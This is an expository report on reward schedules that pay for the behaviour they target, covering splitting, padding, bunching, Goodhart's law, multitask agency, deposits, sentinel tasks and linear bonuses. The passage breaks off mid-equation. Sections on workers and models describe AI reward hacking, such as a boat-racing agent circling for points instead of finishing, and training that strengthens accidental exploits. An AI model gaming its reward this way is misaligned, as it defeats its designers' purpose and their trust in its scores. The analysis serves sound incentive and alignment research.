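# Reward schedules that avoid paying for the behaviour they target

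## How a reward can pay for the behaviour it is meant to stop

A reward schedule is a rule that sets what someone earns based on what they deliver or what an observer sees them do. Employers write such rules when they pay by the piece, governments when they put a bounty on a pest, and AI developers when they score a model's answers during training. Sometimes the rule rewards the behaviour its author wanted to reduce, which economists call a perverse incentive.

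Suppose a museum is losing fossils to careless digging at a quarry, so it offers the diggers $5 for every fossil fragment they bring in. A digger who finds a whole skull would earn $5 for handing it over intact, but $50 if she first smashed it into ten pieces. The scheme was meant to reduce breakage, yet it would pay her an extra $45 for breaking the skull.

The target behaviour is the behaviour that the payer set up the schedule to reduce. For the museum, it is breakage. Elsewhere it might be rats, careless work or wrong answers. A schedule pays for its own target when one more unit of that behaviour raises the earner's income by more than it costs her. Even a small increase in the digger's income can meet this condition, because a hammer blow takes almost no effort.

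### Four kinds of schedule

The museum's offer is quality-blind, meaning that it pays the same for every unit that counts, whatever its quality. Suppose the curator can judge how complete a specimen is, from a few per cent for a chip to 100 per cent for an undamaged skull. The museum could then use a threshold schedule, which pays nothing below a set level of quality and a fixed amount at or above it. Alternatively, it could use a tiered schedule, which pays a fixed amount for each of several quality bands, or a proportional schedule, in which pay rises in a straight line from zero with measured quality.

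| Schedule | The museum's rule | Pay for a skull 90% complete | Pay for a piece that is 30% of a skull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality-blind | $5 for anything that counts as a fragment | $5 | $5 |
| Threshold | Nothing below 80%; $50 from 80% up | $50 | $0 |
| Tiered | $2 below 40%; $20 from 40% to just under 80%; $50 from 80% up | $50 | $2 |
| Proportional | 50 cents for each percentage point | $45 | $15 |

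The one real advantage of the quality-blind schedule is that the curator only has to count. Each alternative requires somebody to measure quality well enough that the diggers cannot fool them. Even under tiers, a digger may profit from breaking up finds, depending on the gaps between the bands.

### Splitting, manufacture and padding

A digger who breaks up a skull because a museum pays per fragment is splitting, which means dividing one good unit into several poorer ones to collect more payments. The only limit is the museum's definition of a fragment, so if splinters count, she has a reason to make them.

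Manufacture means creating more of a harm to collect the payment for removing it. If a museum that has trouble with forgeries offers $5 for every fake fossil handed in, local carvers can make new fakes to collect the reward. The best-known example is a poorly documented story that people in colonial Delhi bred cobras for the bounty on dead ones.

Padding means submitting many low-quality units that are easy to produce, because some will earn a payment and there is no penalty for the rest. For example, a digger who is paid $5 per fossil might fill a sack with gravel, hoping the curator will mistake a few stones for bone. If one stone in fifty is accepted, each stone earns the digger 10 cents on average, and collecting them takes only a shovel. This leaves good fossils intact, but the curator has to sort through fifty stones for every mistaken payment, and any real bone in the sack is harder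 to find.

Bunching, the crowding of results just above a pay boundary, is a fault found only in schedules with boundaries. Under the threshold rule in the table, a digger whose skull is 78 per cent complete would earn $50 for the last two points, so she may well go back to the quarry for a missing tooth or glue on a tooth from another animal. Once the skull reaches 80 per cent, she has no reason to look for more. A proportional schedule avoids bunching because it has no such boundary.

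### Small rewards and Goodhart's law

A schedule can also fail because it pays too little. If the museum offered 50 cents for a complete skull and nothing for anything else, most diggers would ignore the offer, and fossils would go on breaking as before. A higher rate would help, because that schedule rewards keeping skulls whole. Under the fragment schedule, a higher rate would make the problem worse. At $10 a fragment, the gain from smashing the skull into ten pieces rises from $45 to $90.

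The AI survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a reward as misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the order of the designer's preferences. The museum values a whole skull more than ten pieces, but it pays $5 for the whole skull and $50 for the ten pieces, so its payments rank the two outcomes in the opposite order. An offer of 50 cents for a whole skull and nothing for pieces would be low, but it would rank them correctly.

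Goodhart's law is much broader than this. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". (That "target" is a number people try to raise, whereas "target behaviour" in this report means the unwanted behaviour.) *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act in, follows earlier work by Manheim and Garrabrant in listing four mechanisms behind the law. Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever the measure and the goal correlate imperfectly, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone. Extremal Goodhart occurs when selecting strongly on the measure leads to cases outside the range in which the correlation held.

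Neither of those requires anyone to misbehave. The team may end up with some tall players who cannot shoot, but the players did nothing to mislead the scouts. The diggers, however, raise the fragment count directly by destroying what it was meant to measure, which puts them closer to the two mechanisms that the paper labels causal and adversarial.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often the two differ by a very large amount. Long tails favour the harmful form. A museum that paid by the crate and received crates topped up with sand would have met something like the weak form. It would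 waste money and learn nothing from the number of crates, but the skulls would be intact. Paying by the fragment belongs with the strong form, and is a special case of it because the museum pays directly for the breakage.

### Kerr's folly

The classic statement of the problem in management research is Kerr's (1995) *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of a paper he first published in 1975. It collects systems that reward conduct the rewarder hopes to discourage and give nothing for the conduct the rewarder wants. Not all of his examples fit that description. He complains that universities hope for good teaching but reward publications, so professors neglect their students. But no university introduced those rewards to stop people publishing, so the example shows one goal being neglected in favour of another, which is a milder problem than the museum's.

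Kerr notes that under a US government scheme, an employee who reports a fraud can collect up to 30 per cent of the amount, with no stated limit on the payment. An employee who discovers a $1 million fraud could earn up to $300,000 by reporting it now, or up to $3 million by waiting until it has grown to $10 million, and might even help it grow. The reward could therefore lead employees to manufacture more of the fraud it is meant to stop, although Kerr names no whistleblower who did this.

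Kerr gives figures for Broward County, Florida, where courts paid psychiatrists $325 for examining an elderly or disabled person if they found the person incapacitated, and $125 if they found the person competent. Of 598 proceedings that began and ended in 1993, 570 ended in a verdict of incapacitation. This does not establish that the fees produced the verdicts, because families presumably start such proceedings mostly when something is already wrong, and Kerr gives no comparison with a county that paid the same fee either way.

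His most instructive example is the claims division of an insurance company, because it contains both a reward that was too small and a reward that worked backwards. The company gave annual rises of 5 per cent to "outstanding" workers (at most two in each section), 4 per cent to nearly everybody else, and 3 per cent to people whom many other firms would have dismissed. The steps in this tiered schedule were so small that many employees were indifferent to the extra point. They cared much more about the absence rule, under which three absences or late arrivals in six months cost a worker the entire rise. The company counted occasions rather than days, so an absence of ten days counted the same as one of two. A worker on a second absence who feared a third could therefore stay at home until the first was more than six months old. The rule against absence thus rewarded longer absences. This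 is the reverse of splitting, because the worker merges two short absences into one long one to keep the count down.

Kerr partly blames managers' fascination with simple, quantifiable standards for reward systems that encourage the behaviour they are meant to stop. He thinks such standards can succeed where work is highly predictable, but tend to displace the real goal elsewhere. He also suspects that some people who set rewards are hypocrites who may be getting exactly what they want while claiming otherwise. He approves of inspecting the lawn before paying the neighbour's boy five dollars for cutting it, which is a small example of a threshold schedule.

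In *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, Boettger and Greer (1994) replied that the supposed folly often makes sense, because organisations frequently have to serve two contradictory goals at once. This is a fair reply about universities, which want research as well as teaching, but it does little to justify the quarry's scheme, since a smashed skull serves none of the museum's purposes. Kerr's paper is mostly a collection of illustrations. It makes a good case that many schedules reward one behaviour while hoping for another, but it offers little measurement of how strongly people respond to them.

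### Workers and models

Economists analyse arrangements like the museum's as a relation between a principal, who pays, and an agent, who does the work and knows more about it. The digger knows whether a break is old or fresh, but the curator may be unable to tell. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes the ideal remedy as a complete contingent contract, which fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. People routinely cannot write one, because they fail to foresee some events, cannot verify others, and find many of the rest too expensive to specify. An order for 100 pounds of peas at $200, for example, sets the same payment whether the peas arrive fresh or rotten.

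In reinforcement learning, a method of training AI systems, a policy takes the place of the agent. The policy is the model's way of choosing actions. It acts, a program or another model scores the result, and training adjusts the policy towards whatever scored highly. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this cycle for language models. The model writes many responses to each prompt, a reward model trained on human preferences between texts scores them, and an update to the model's parameters makes the better-scoring text more likely. Then the cycle repeats. Lambert calls the score "at best a proxy objective", so it can go wrong much as a price list can. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recall a system that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game, with the game's points as the reward. It learned to spin in circles around the targets that gave points, and never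 finished the race. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a trained system earns high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) notes that the economic and technical problems are closely related. However, a worker and a model come to the bad behaviour in different ways. A worker anticipates the schedule: the digger reads the price list, works out that ten pieces pay more than one, and breaks the fossil before the museum has paid her anything. She also has purposes of her own, and if she loves fossils she may forgo the $45 she would gain by breaking one. The schedule changes a model during training, and the change depends on what the model happens to do.

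Suppose a simulated digger smashes one skull in a hundred by accident, under the museum's original prices. Its average reward per skull is 0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.45. Many training methods compare the reward for each attempt with the average. The reward for the smashed skull is 44.55 above average and the reward for each careful delivery is 0.45 below, so the update makes smashing more likely. More skulls break in the next round, and the next update makes smashing more likely still. The policy does not need to represent the price list or want money for this to happen. If it had never smashed a skull, the reward could not have strengthened smashing, however high the price.

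Turner (2022) makes the general argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and that a system rewarded for putting away trash may come to seek out trash without ever seeking reward. He limits the claim to methods that adjust the policy directly from reward, and says he has not analysed training that starts from a pretrained language model, which is now the usual case. One commenter in an online discussion, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, argues that the claim fails even within these limits, because training can produce a system that itself learns.

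Wang and colleagues point out that large models can reason about how their developers evaluate them, which brings recent models closer to working out what a schedule rewards, as a worker can. The difference between worker and model is then one of degree, but it still affects where a designer should look for problems. A designer should first check what the schedule offers a worker who thinks it through. If the spec is for a model in training, the designer must also check whether the schedule happens to reward anything the policy already does occasionally.

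## Theory: why pay that ignores quality attracts poor work

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard economic account of what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. Earlier models of incentive pay usually gave the worker a single task. Paying her by results made her work harder but also exposed her income to luck, so the employer had to balance effort against risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the worker several tasks, or one task with several aspects. Incentive pay then also affects how she divides her attention among them, so a piece rate can lead her to produce more at the expense of quality.

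### Speed against care

Suppose the museum employs a preparator to clean rock off its fossils. She divides her attention between speed, which raises the number of fossils she finishes, and care, which keeps them free of scratches. The museum can count fossils but can't reliably tell a fresh scratch from an old one.

In the model her wage is αx + β, where β is a fixed sum, x is measured output and α is the piece rate. Measured output is her effort on speed plus random noise. She chooses her effort to make her expected wage, minus the personal cost of the effort and an allowance for risk, as large as possible. The risk depends on the piece rate and the noise, and she controls neither, so she adds effort to each task until a little more would cost her exactly what it pays:

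αᵢ = Cᵢ(t)

Here αᵢ is the rate of pay for task i, and Cᵢ(t) is the cost to her of a little more effort on that task, given everything else she is doing.

The worker is paid nothing for care. If speed and care draw on the same pool of attention, an extra minute of either takes the same effort, but only a minute spent on speed earns money. She therefore spends every minute on speed, and care falls to its minimum, which is zero in this version of the model. Even a piece rate of one cent would have that effect, which is too extreme to take literally. If the two tasks compete less directly for her attention, she takes less care but still takes some.

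Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive how high the piece rate should be when nobody can measure care. If the count of fossils contains no noise, their formula reduces to

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂)

B₁ is the value to the museum of a little more speed, B₂ is the value of a little more care, and the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of care she drops for each unit of speed she adds. Suppose a unit of speed is worth $10, a unit of care is worth $8, and she drops half a unit of care for each extra unit of speed. The best rate is then $10 − $4 = $6. If a unit of care were worth $24, the formula would give $10 − $12 = −$2, so the museum should charge her for each fossil she finishes. But she could avoid the charge by finishing fewer, so the museum can do no better than a rate of zero, even though it can count fossils perfectly and wants more of them.

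The best piece rate depends on the sign of C₁₂, which is positive when effort on one task makes the other more tiring. If attention to one task instead makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the best piece rate is higher than it would be for speed alone. A museum therefore cannot tell from the accuracy of its count whether a piece rate is a good idea.

### When a fixed wage is best

The paper's strongest result concerns a homeowner who hires a building contractor. The homeowner can easily check whether the work finishes on time, but she cannot measure attention to detail, and a job done without any is worthless to her. Among contracts in which pay varies linearly with the measure, Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best one pays a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality, even if the contractor does not mind risk.

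The proof depends on two assumptions. The first is that people do some work without an incentive. The preparator might be content to work six hours a day for a fixed wage and divide the time as the museum asks. With a piece rate she might work eight hours, all spent on speed, and the museum would get more fossils, but ruined ones. But if she did nothing without a piece rate, the museum would get nothing for a fixed wage. The second assumption is that the unmeasured part of the job is essential. A museum that could accept scratches might prefer the eight hours of fast work.

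Holmstrom and Milgrom use the argument to explain why piece rates are fairly rare in manufacturing, and why firms that do use them often monitor quality closely. They also cite research on the electronic components industry by Anderson and Schmittlein, who found that difficulty in measuring an individual's sales was the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff or used independent agents. The finding fits the theory, but Holmstrom and Milgrom offer two separate explanations for it, so it is weak evidence for either.

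Another remedy is to give one worker the easily measured tasks, with a strong incentive, and give the rest to someone else. This would work for a museum that wanted fossils cleaned and visitors guided. It is of little use for speed and care, because the person cleaning a fossil has to supply both, a difficulty that Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge.

The preparator only neglects quality, but the diggers at the quarry destroyed it. The model can also explain their behaviour, because it allows a performance measure to respond to activities the employer never wanted. Breaking skulls is one such activity, and it raises the count with little effort.

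### Unmeasured quality in trained models

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the multitask model to AI. They treat a trained model as if it divided a fixed budget of effort among several aspects of quality. The weight on each aspect is a mixture of how much the designer values it and how much the evaluation rewards it. They prove that an aspect the evaluation misses gets less effort than the designer would choose.

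Suppose a designer values accuracy and clarity equally, but the evaluation scores only clarity, and the model acts on the average of the designer's and the evaluation's weights. If the designer and the evaluation both give clarity a weight of 1, the averages are 1 for clarity and 0.5 for accuracy. If accuracy and clarity each rise with the square root of the effort spent on them, the model puts 80 per cent of its effort into clarity and 20 per cent into accuracy, where the designer wanted an even split. The total quality, as the designer values it, falls by only about 5 per cent.

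Wang and Huang call reward hacking "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". Their theorem implies that some distortion will remain as long as the evaluation is incomplete, but the distortion could be small enough to ignore. Its size depends on how strongly the evaluation drives behaviour, which the theory does not specify and which has to be measured in experiments.

### Who sends in reports

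Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker already has the job, but an open offer also affects who takes part. A bug bounty is a payment a company offers outsiders for reporting security flaws in its software. Suppose the bounty is $500 for each report the company's reviewers accept. A careful report costs a researcher $200 in time, and reviewers accept half of such reports. Someone else uses an AI model to generate reports at 10 cents each, and reviewers accept one in 200.

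| | Careful report | Generated report |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the sender | $200 | $0.10 |
| Chance of acceptance | 1 in 2 | 1 in 200 |
| Average bounty per report sent | $250 | $2.50 |
| Average profit with no deposit | $50 | $2.40 |
| Average profit with a $2.50 deposit | $48.75 | −$0.09 |
| Reviewing cost per accepted report, at $60 a review | $120 | $12,000 |

Both kinds of report are profitable to send. The profit on a generated report is small, but the sender can produce thousands of them, and he makes money as long as reviewers accept more than one in 5,000. But an acceptable generated report costs the company much more, because it has to pay $12,000 for 200 reviews to find one, and then pay the $500 bounty. The sender makes $480 on those 200 reports.

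This bounty takes quality into account by paying nothing for a bad report, yet it still attracts padding. Paying only for good work doesn't keep out poor work when failed submissions carry no penalty.

Cutting the bounty would make matters worse. The careful researcher gives up once it falls below $400, but generated reports stay profitable until it falls below $20, so between those amounts the company would receive only generated reports.

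A deposit works better. Suppose each sender puts down $2.50, which the company returns if it accepts the report and keeps if it does not. If p is the chance of acceptance, B the bounty, c the cost of the report and D the deposit, the sender's average profit is

pB − c − (1 − p)D

Someone who submits a generated report loses the deposit 199 times in 200, at an average cost of $2.49, which turns the profit of $2.40 into a loss of about 9 cents. The careful researcher loses hers half the time and still makes $48.75. With these numbers, any deposit between about $2.42 and $100 would deter generated reports without deterring careful ones.

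The deposit works only as a deterrent. If the generated reports kept coming, the company would collect $497.50 in forfeited deposits for each report it accepted, far less than the $12,000 it spends on reviews.

A deposit of $2.50 also leaves very little margin. If reviewers began to accept one generated report in 100, perhaps because the reports had improved or the reviewers were tired, the deposit would have to rise to about $4.95. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on academic peer review, describes a model by Bergstrom and Gross in which extra submissions strain reviewers and make them less accurate, which encourages still more submissions. A company worried about this would want a larger deposit. A $50 deposit would keep out generated reports until reviewers accepted about 9 per cent of them, and at that rate the company would need only about 11 reviews to find a good one.

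### What can go wrong with deposits

A larger deposit is harder on honest researchers. At $50 per report, a newcomer with ten reports awaiting review would have $500 tied up, which some newcomers do not have. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, point out that deposits are also harder on researchers without conventional banking.

Academic journals face the same problem when they charge authors to submit. *The Price of Submission* (Fourie, 2026) found that 113 of 500 highly ranked economics journals do so, with a median fee of $143. It cites research by Oldford, Fiset and Armenakyan that found such fees limit the options of accounting and finance authors with fewer resources. Fourie notes that a fee selects the authors who most value the attempt, who may not be those with the best work. A deposit selects somewhat better because people whose work succeeds get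 their money back. But neither necessarily reduces the total amount of reviewing, because authors deterred by one journal may try another, and people who generate bug reports can move to a company that asks for no deposit.

A quota on submissions requires no cash. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) compares quotas with fees that produce the same reviewing load. A quota makes authors choose their best manuscripts, whereas under some conditions a fee prices some authors out entirely. But a quota also holds back an author who has an unusually good batch. In bug bounties, a quota would probably work only if companies could stop people from opening new accounts.

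Wrongful rejection is a more serious problem for the careful researcher. If reviewers' mistakes reduced her chance of acceptance from 50 to 45 per cent, she would still make $25 a report with no deposit but would lose $2.50 a report with a $50 deposit. Such mistakes seem to happen. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), a study of 9,942 disclosed bug bounty reports, found that nearly identical reports can get different outcomes and that reporters with higher reputations do slightly better. The study calls this evidence preliminary, but if it is right, newcomers are more likely to lose a deposit and less able to afford it. A company that keeps forfeited deposits also has a financial reason to reject borderline reports. It could return the deposit for any rejected report made in good faith, as at least one platform does, but its reviewers would then have to judge good faith too.

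Oyama and colleagues are more pessimistic about deposits than the calculation above. In their model, researchers and attackers race to find the same serious flaws. Rules against spam raise the cost of taking part for researchers but not for attackers, who never use the platform. When this cost rises in their main numerical case, the number of skilled researchers falls from about 26 to 9, and attackers reach more flaws first. The company gains only if reviewing is expensive enough for the savings to outweigh the extra damage, and this threshold is higher for companies with more to lose from a breach.

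However, this model assumes that nobody sends junk reports. The number of reports depends on how hard skilled researchers search, so the rules can reduce the reviewing bill only by driving those researchers away. A $2.50 deposit has nearly all its effect on people who send generated reports, so the model is a better guide to rules that take up a lot of careful researchers' time, such as a demand for a working demonstration of every flaw.

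### When AI makes adequate work cheap

Workers in an ordinary job can also gain more from quick work than from careful work. In *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) model an employer who sees the result but not the effort, and who cannot make the worker pay for a bad result. In their model, careful work always produces a good result, while quick work only sometimes does. They assume that AI reduces the effort needed for quick work more than for careful work, citing evidence that AI tools mainly help people reach an acceptable standard.

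Suppose careful work always succeeds and costs the worker $60 in effort, while quick work succeeds 80 per cent of the time and costs her $40. The employer must pay at least $100 for a good result to make careful work worthwhile. At that rate, she nets 100 − 60 = $40 from careful work and an average of 80 − 40 = $40 from quick work. If AI reduces the two costs to $50 and $20, the necessary payment rises to $150. Careful work has become easier, but quick work now saves her $30 in effort instead of $20.

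The employer may then stop asking for care. If a good result is worth $500, careful work earned the employer $400 before AI and would earn $350 afterwards. Offering $25 for a good result, which just covers the cost of quick work, would earn the employer $380 on average. So the employer switches to quick work and makes $20 less than before AI, while the worker loses her $40. This outcome depends on the assumption about costs. An AI tool that mainly made careful checking easier would have the opposite effect on the payment.

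### Incentive collapse

Many companies now pay people to check an AI's output, for example by correcting its image labels. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) studies what happens to these workers as the AI improves, building on a paradox that Bastani and Cachon described in 2025.

The AI is wrong with probability p. The worker chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, and catches a share q(e) of the AI's errors. If she makes no effort, she simply submits what the AI gave her. Her output is correct with probability 1 − p(1 − q(e)), and she receives R for each correct output. Extra effort can raise her pay only when the AI has made a mistake, so she stops adding effort where

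R × p × q′(e) = c′(e)

The left side is the extra pay from a little more effort, and the right side is its extra cost. When p falls to a tenth of its former value, R must be ten times as large to keep her effort the same. Yin and colleagues prove that under any linear pay rule of this kind, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p.

Suppose a worker who puts in effort e catches a share e of the errors, and this effort costs her e²/2 dollars per item. The employer wants her to catch 80 per cent of errors, which costs her 32 cents an item.

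| AI error rate | Payment needed per correct item |
|---|---|
| 10% | $8 |
| 1% | $80 |
| 0.1% | $800 |

At an error rate of 1 per cent, a worker who does nothing earns an average of $79.20 an item, and a worker who catches 80 per cent of errors earns $79.84. The employer spends nearly $80 an item to create a 64-cent difference, because almost all of the money rewards the AI's accuracy.

The result assumes that pay can never be negative. An employer who paid $1 for each correct item and fined the worker $79 for each wrong one would create the same $80 difference, at an average cost of 84 cents an item. But few workers could afford to risk a $79 fine. Newcomers face a milder form of this problem with deposits.

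Yin and colleagues also cover more complicated rules, such as bonuses for overall accuracy. For a worker who is indifferent to risk, their proof shows only that the payment must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/p. That is far slower growth, since the logarithm only triples as the error rate falls from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The proof also requires one fixed rule to sustain effort at every error rate, and an employer who knows the error rate can do better. At 1 per cent, the employer could pay about $98 for a batch of 100 items only if all of them are correct. With the same costs as before, the worker would still choose to catch 80 per cent of errors, and her pay would average about 80 cents an item. But the employer would have to verify whole batches, and the worker would lose all her pay for a batch if she missed a single error. The collapse is therefore a serious problem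 for pay per correct item, but it is less general than the theorem first suggests.

### Planted errors

The remedy that Yin and colleagues propose is to plant sentinel tasks, which are items where the employer knows that the AI's answer is wrong and knows the right one. Each item is a sentinel with probability ρ, and the worker earns a bonus b for each sentinel she corrects. If she is indifferent to risk, she chooses her effort so that

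ρ × b × q′(e) = c′(e)

The AI's error rate does not appear in this equation. With the costs used above, effort equals ρ × b. If one item in ten is a sentinel, a bonus of $8 makes her catch 80 per cent of errors, and the bonuses average 64 cents an item however accurate the AI becomes. The employer must also cover basic pay and the cost of making the sentinels, and the worker spends a tenth of her time on items whose answers the employer already knows.

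The method relies on workers not recognising a sentinel before they check it. If they always could, they would work only on the sentinels and accept everything else the AI produced. Partial recognition does less damage. If workers put the chance that an ordinary item is a sentinel at 80 per cent of its original value, their effort on that item falls from 0.8 to 0.64.

The safest sentinels are real mistakes that the AI made and someone has since corrected, because nothing about them looks artificial. A very accurate AI makes few mistakes, so the employer may have to alter correct answers instead. If the alteration is too small, a careful worker may reasonably let it pass, and if it is too large, the worker can spot the sentinel.

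The employer also needs to know roughly how workers respond to money. In simulations by Yin and colleagues, their method still gave more precise estimates than the alternatives when workers supplied only 25 to 75 per cent of the expected effort. In their main simulations, it reduced the budget needed for a given precision by about 80 per cent with data from an election survey and about 70 per cent with data on protein structure. But the simulated workers were programmed to follow the effort equation, so these savings do not show how real people would respond to planted errors.

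## Theory: what thresholds, tiers and proportional pay do instead

Under the museum's flat fee, a digger gained $45 by smashing a skull. The museum could remove that gain by changing how pay depends on the size of each find, and it would not need to watch anyone dig.

### The condition against splitting

Let w(x) be the pay for a find of size x. A digger who breaks a find of size a + b into two pieces gives up w(a + b) and collects w(a) + w(b). Breaking never pays as long as

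w(a + b) ≥ w(a) + w(b)

for all sizes a and b.

A fixed fee of f per item fails this test because the left side is f and the right side is 2f. Someone who breaks an item into n pieces collects nf, which is (n − 1)f more than the fee for the whole item. With a $5 fee and ten pieces, the gain is $45, as in the digger's case.

Proportional pay narrowly passes the test. At 50 cents for each percentage point of a skull, a 90 per cent complete skull earns $45. Broken into three pieces of 30 per cent, it earns $15 per piece, which is the same total. Breaking it takes some effort and usually loses a few chips, so the digger does slightly better by not breaking it.

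Proportional pay also gives no reward for merging, which means joining small pieces to earn more than they would apart. Merging earns more whenever the left side of the condition is larger than the right. A schedule that rewards neither splitting nor merging must therefore keep the two sides equal at every size. If pay is never negative, only a straight line from zero does that.

However, proportional pay gives the digger almost no reason to be careful. The museum values a whole skull more than three pieces of one, but she earns the same for either, so she may dig faster and break more by accident. The museum could instead pay half a cent times the square of the percentage. A 90 per cent skull would then earn $40.50, and three pieces of 30 per cent would earn only $13.50 in total. But she could also glue together two 45 per cent halves from different animals and earn $40.50 instead of $20.25.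 The museum can use this schedule if its curator is good at detecting glued specimens.

A small charge per item is a milder remedy. If the museum uses the proportional rate but deducts $1 for each item, the whole skull earns $44 and the three pieces together earn $42. If it also charges the dollar for items it rejects, the charge deters people from handing in gravel, much as the deposit deterred generated bug reports.

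### How tiers can still reward breakage

Suppose the museum pays $1 for a piece under 5 cm, $10 for a piece from 5 to 20 cm, and $50 for anything longer.

| Length of find | Pay if left whole | Pay for ten equal scraps | Pay if cut into as many pieces of at least 5 cm as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | $10 | $10 | $20 |
| 20 cm | $10 | $10 | $40 |
| 24 cm | $50 | $10 | $40 |
| 30 cm | $50 | $10 | $60 |

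Smashing a large bone into scraps no longer pays. A digger would need 51 scraps to gain from breaking a $50 bone, and the museum could prevent this by refusing slivers. But a digger who cuts a 10 cm bone into two 5 cm pieces still doubles her pay, and even a 30 cm bone earns more in six pieces than in one.

The bands are too wide. If the top of a band is at least twice the bottom, someone can cut its longest pieces in half and collect the full payment for each half. The middle band runs from 5 to 20 cm, so its top is four times its bottom. The top band has no upper limit, so a 42 cm bone cut into two 21 cm pieces earns $100 instead of $50.

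Some tiered schedules do satisfy the condition. The museum could pay $10 for every full 5 cm, so that a bone of 5 to just under 10 cm earns $10, one of 10 to just under 15 cm earns $20, and so on. The four bones in the table would then earn $20, $40, $40 and $60 if left whole. These match the amounts in the last column, so a digger gains nothing by cutting them. Cutting a bone never raises the total payment under this schedule and can lower it. For example, an 8 cm bone earns $10, but two 4 cm pieces earn nothing. For the same reason, someone could glue two 4 cm pieces together and collect $10. Any stepped schedule that prevents splitting leaves some gain from joining pieces.

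### Straight-line bonuses

Managers can exploit steps in pay by moving profit between years. Suppose a manager gets a $100,000 bonus in any year when profit reaches $10 million. In December, this year's profit stands at $9.8 million, and she expects $10.5 million next year. By offering customers discounts to order early, she can take $300,000 from next year's profit and add $250,000 to this year's. Profit is then $10.05 million this year and $10.2 million next year, so she earns two bonuses instead of one. The company loses $50,000 to the discounts and pays an extra $100,000 in bonuses.

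If she received 1 per cent of profit instead, her pay over the two years would depend only on the total. The discounts would reduce it from $203,000 to $202,500, so she would leave the orders alone. As with fossils, when pay rises in a straight line from zero, dividing the total differently doesn't change the pay.

Jensen (2003), in *Paying People to Lie*, argued on these grounds for straight-line bonuses, with no jumps or bends in the line that relates pay to performance. In one of his examples, managers at a heavy equipment manufacturer collected their bonuses by shipping unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands so that they could record the sales early. They then finished assembling the machines, at great cost, in a warehouse near the customer.

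Managers who have already missed a target have the opposite incentive. Bad news can't reduce this year's bonus any further, and reporting it early makes next year's target easier to meet. Jensen watched the top managers of another manufacturer announce in September that prices would rise by 10 per cent on 2 January, which encouraged customers to order before the year ended. In November, when it was clear they would miss their bonuses anyway, they announced the largest quarterly loss in the company's history.

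Targets also affect what managers tell their superiors. A manager who expects a bonus for reaching a target has a reason to understate what her division can do, and superiors who know this overstate what they expect. Jensen describes a company where actual revenues and expenses differed from the plan by at least 10 per cent over five years. Only net income, on which the bonuses depended, matched the plan. Bunching would produce this pattern, but one company's accounts are weak evidence.

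Jensen concedes that the evidence on costs "is not extensive", yet he believes that fixing these systems could sometimes raise productivity by 50 to 100 per cent. His cases don't support that estimate, because they include no comparison with similar companies where pay rose linearly with performance.

He also goes too far in claiming that purely linear pay gives people no incentive to lie. In one of his own cases, investigators found that the Korean unit of Lernout & Hauspie, a speech-technology company, had invented 70 per cent of the nearly $160 million in sales it reported. The managers were chasing bonuses tied to sales targets, but a plain commission would also have paid them for invented sales. Linear pay does remove the extra reward for the last few sales before a target, but its protection against moving profit between years depends on the manager expecting to be there next year at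 the same rate.

### Penalties that leave no reason to stop

Steps cause a similar problem in punishments. Suppose thieves can sell fossils from the quarry for $30 each. The museum fines anyone it catches $200, however many they took, and it catches one thief in four. The average fine is therefore $50, which is enough to deter someone who would take a single fossil. Someone who takes ten makes $300 and faces the same average fine. Once a thief has taken one fossil, the fine gives him no reason to leave the other nine.

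The economist George Stigler called the missing incentive marginal deterrence. A punishment deters the larger offence only if the extra expected penalty exceeds the extra gain. A fine of $200 per fossil would meet this condition, since each additional fossil would bring the thief $30 but add $50 to his expected fine.

The insurance company that Kerr described made the same mistake when it counted absences and ignored their length.

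Marginal deterrence can also require a lighter penalty for small offences. If the law limits the museum's fines to $200 in total, the museum has to charge less than $200 for one fossil so that it can charge more for ten. More people may then take a single fossil. The fine also shouldn't rise much faster than the number taken, or thieves will make more trips and take one fossil each time.

### Paying creators when generated content is free

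*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) studies whether a platform can pay people in a way that encourages them to make pictures, videos or other content by hand, even though the platform can't tell which items came from an AI model.

In his model, creators and consumers have different tastes within a single topic. If the topic is a dog playing with a tennis ball, some want a particular breed and others a particular background. Each creator can either make one item by hand, at cost c and to her own taste, or generate one at no cost. A generated item falls at a random point in the range of tastes, more often among popular styles that the AI model has learned well.

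A creator's revenue from an item of type x is

V(x) = (1 − γ) × (p/q)^α

Here 1 − γ is the creator's share of the revenue, p is the density of consumers who want that type, and q is the density of content that supplies it. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly scarcity raises revenue. A creator therefore earns more by serving a neglected taste than by adding to a crowded style.

Now suppose the platform adds a flat payment of w to every item. If V(g) is the average revenue from a generated item, the advantage of working by hand is

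[V(x) + w − c] − [V(g) + w] = V(x) − V(g) − c

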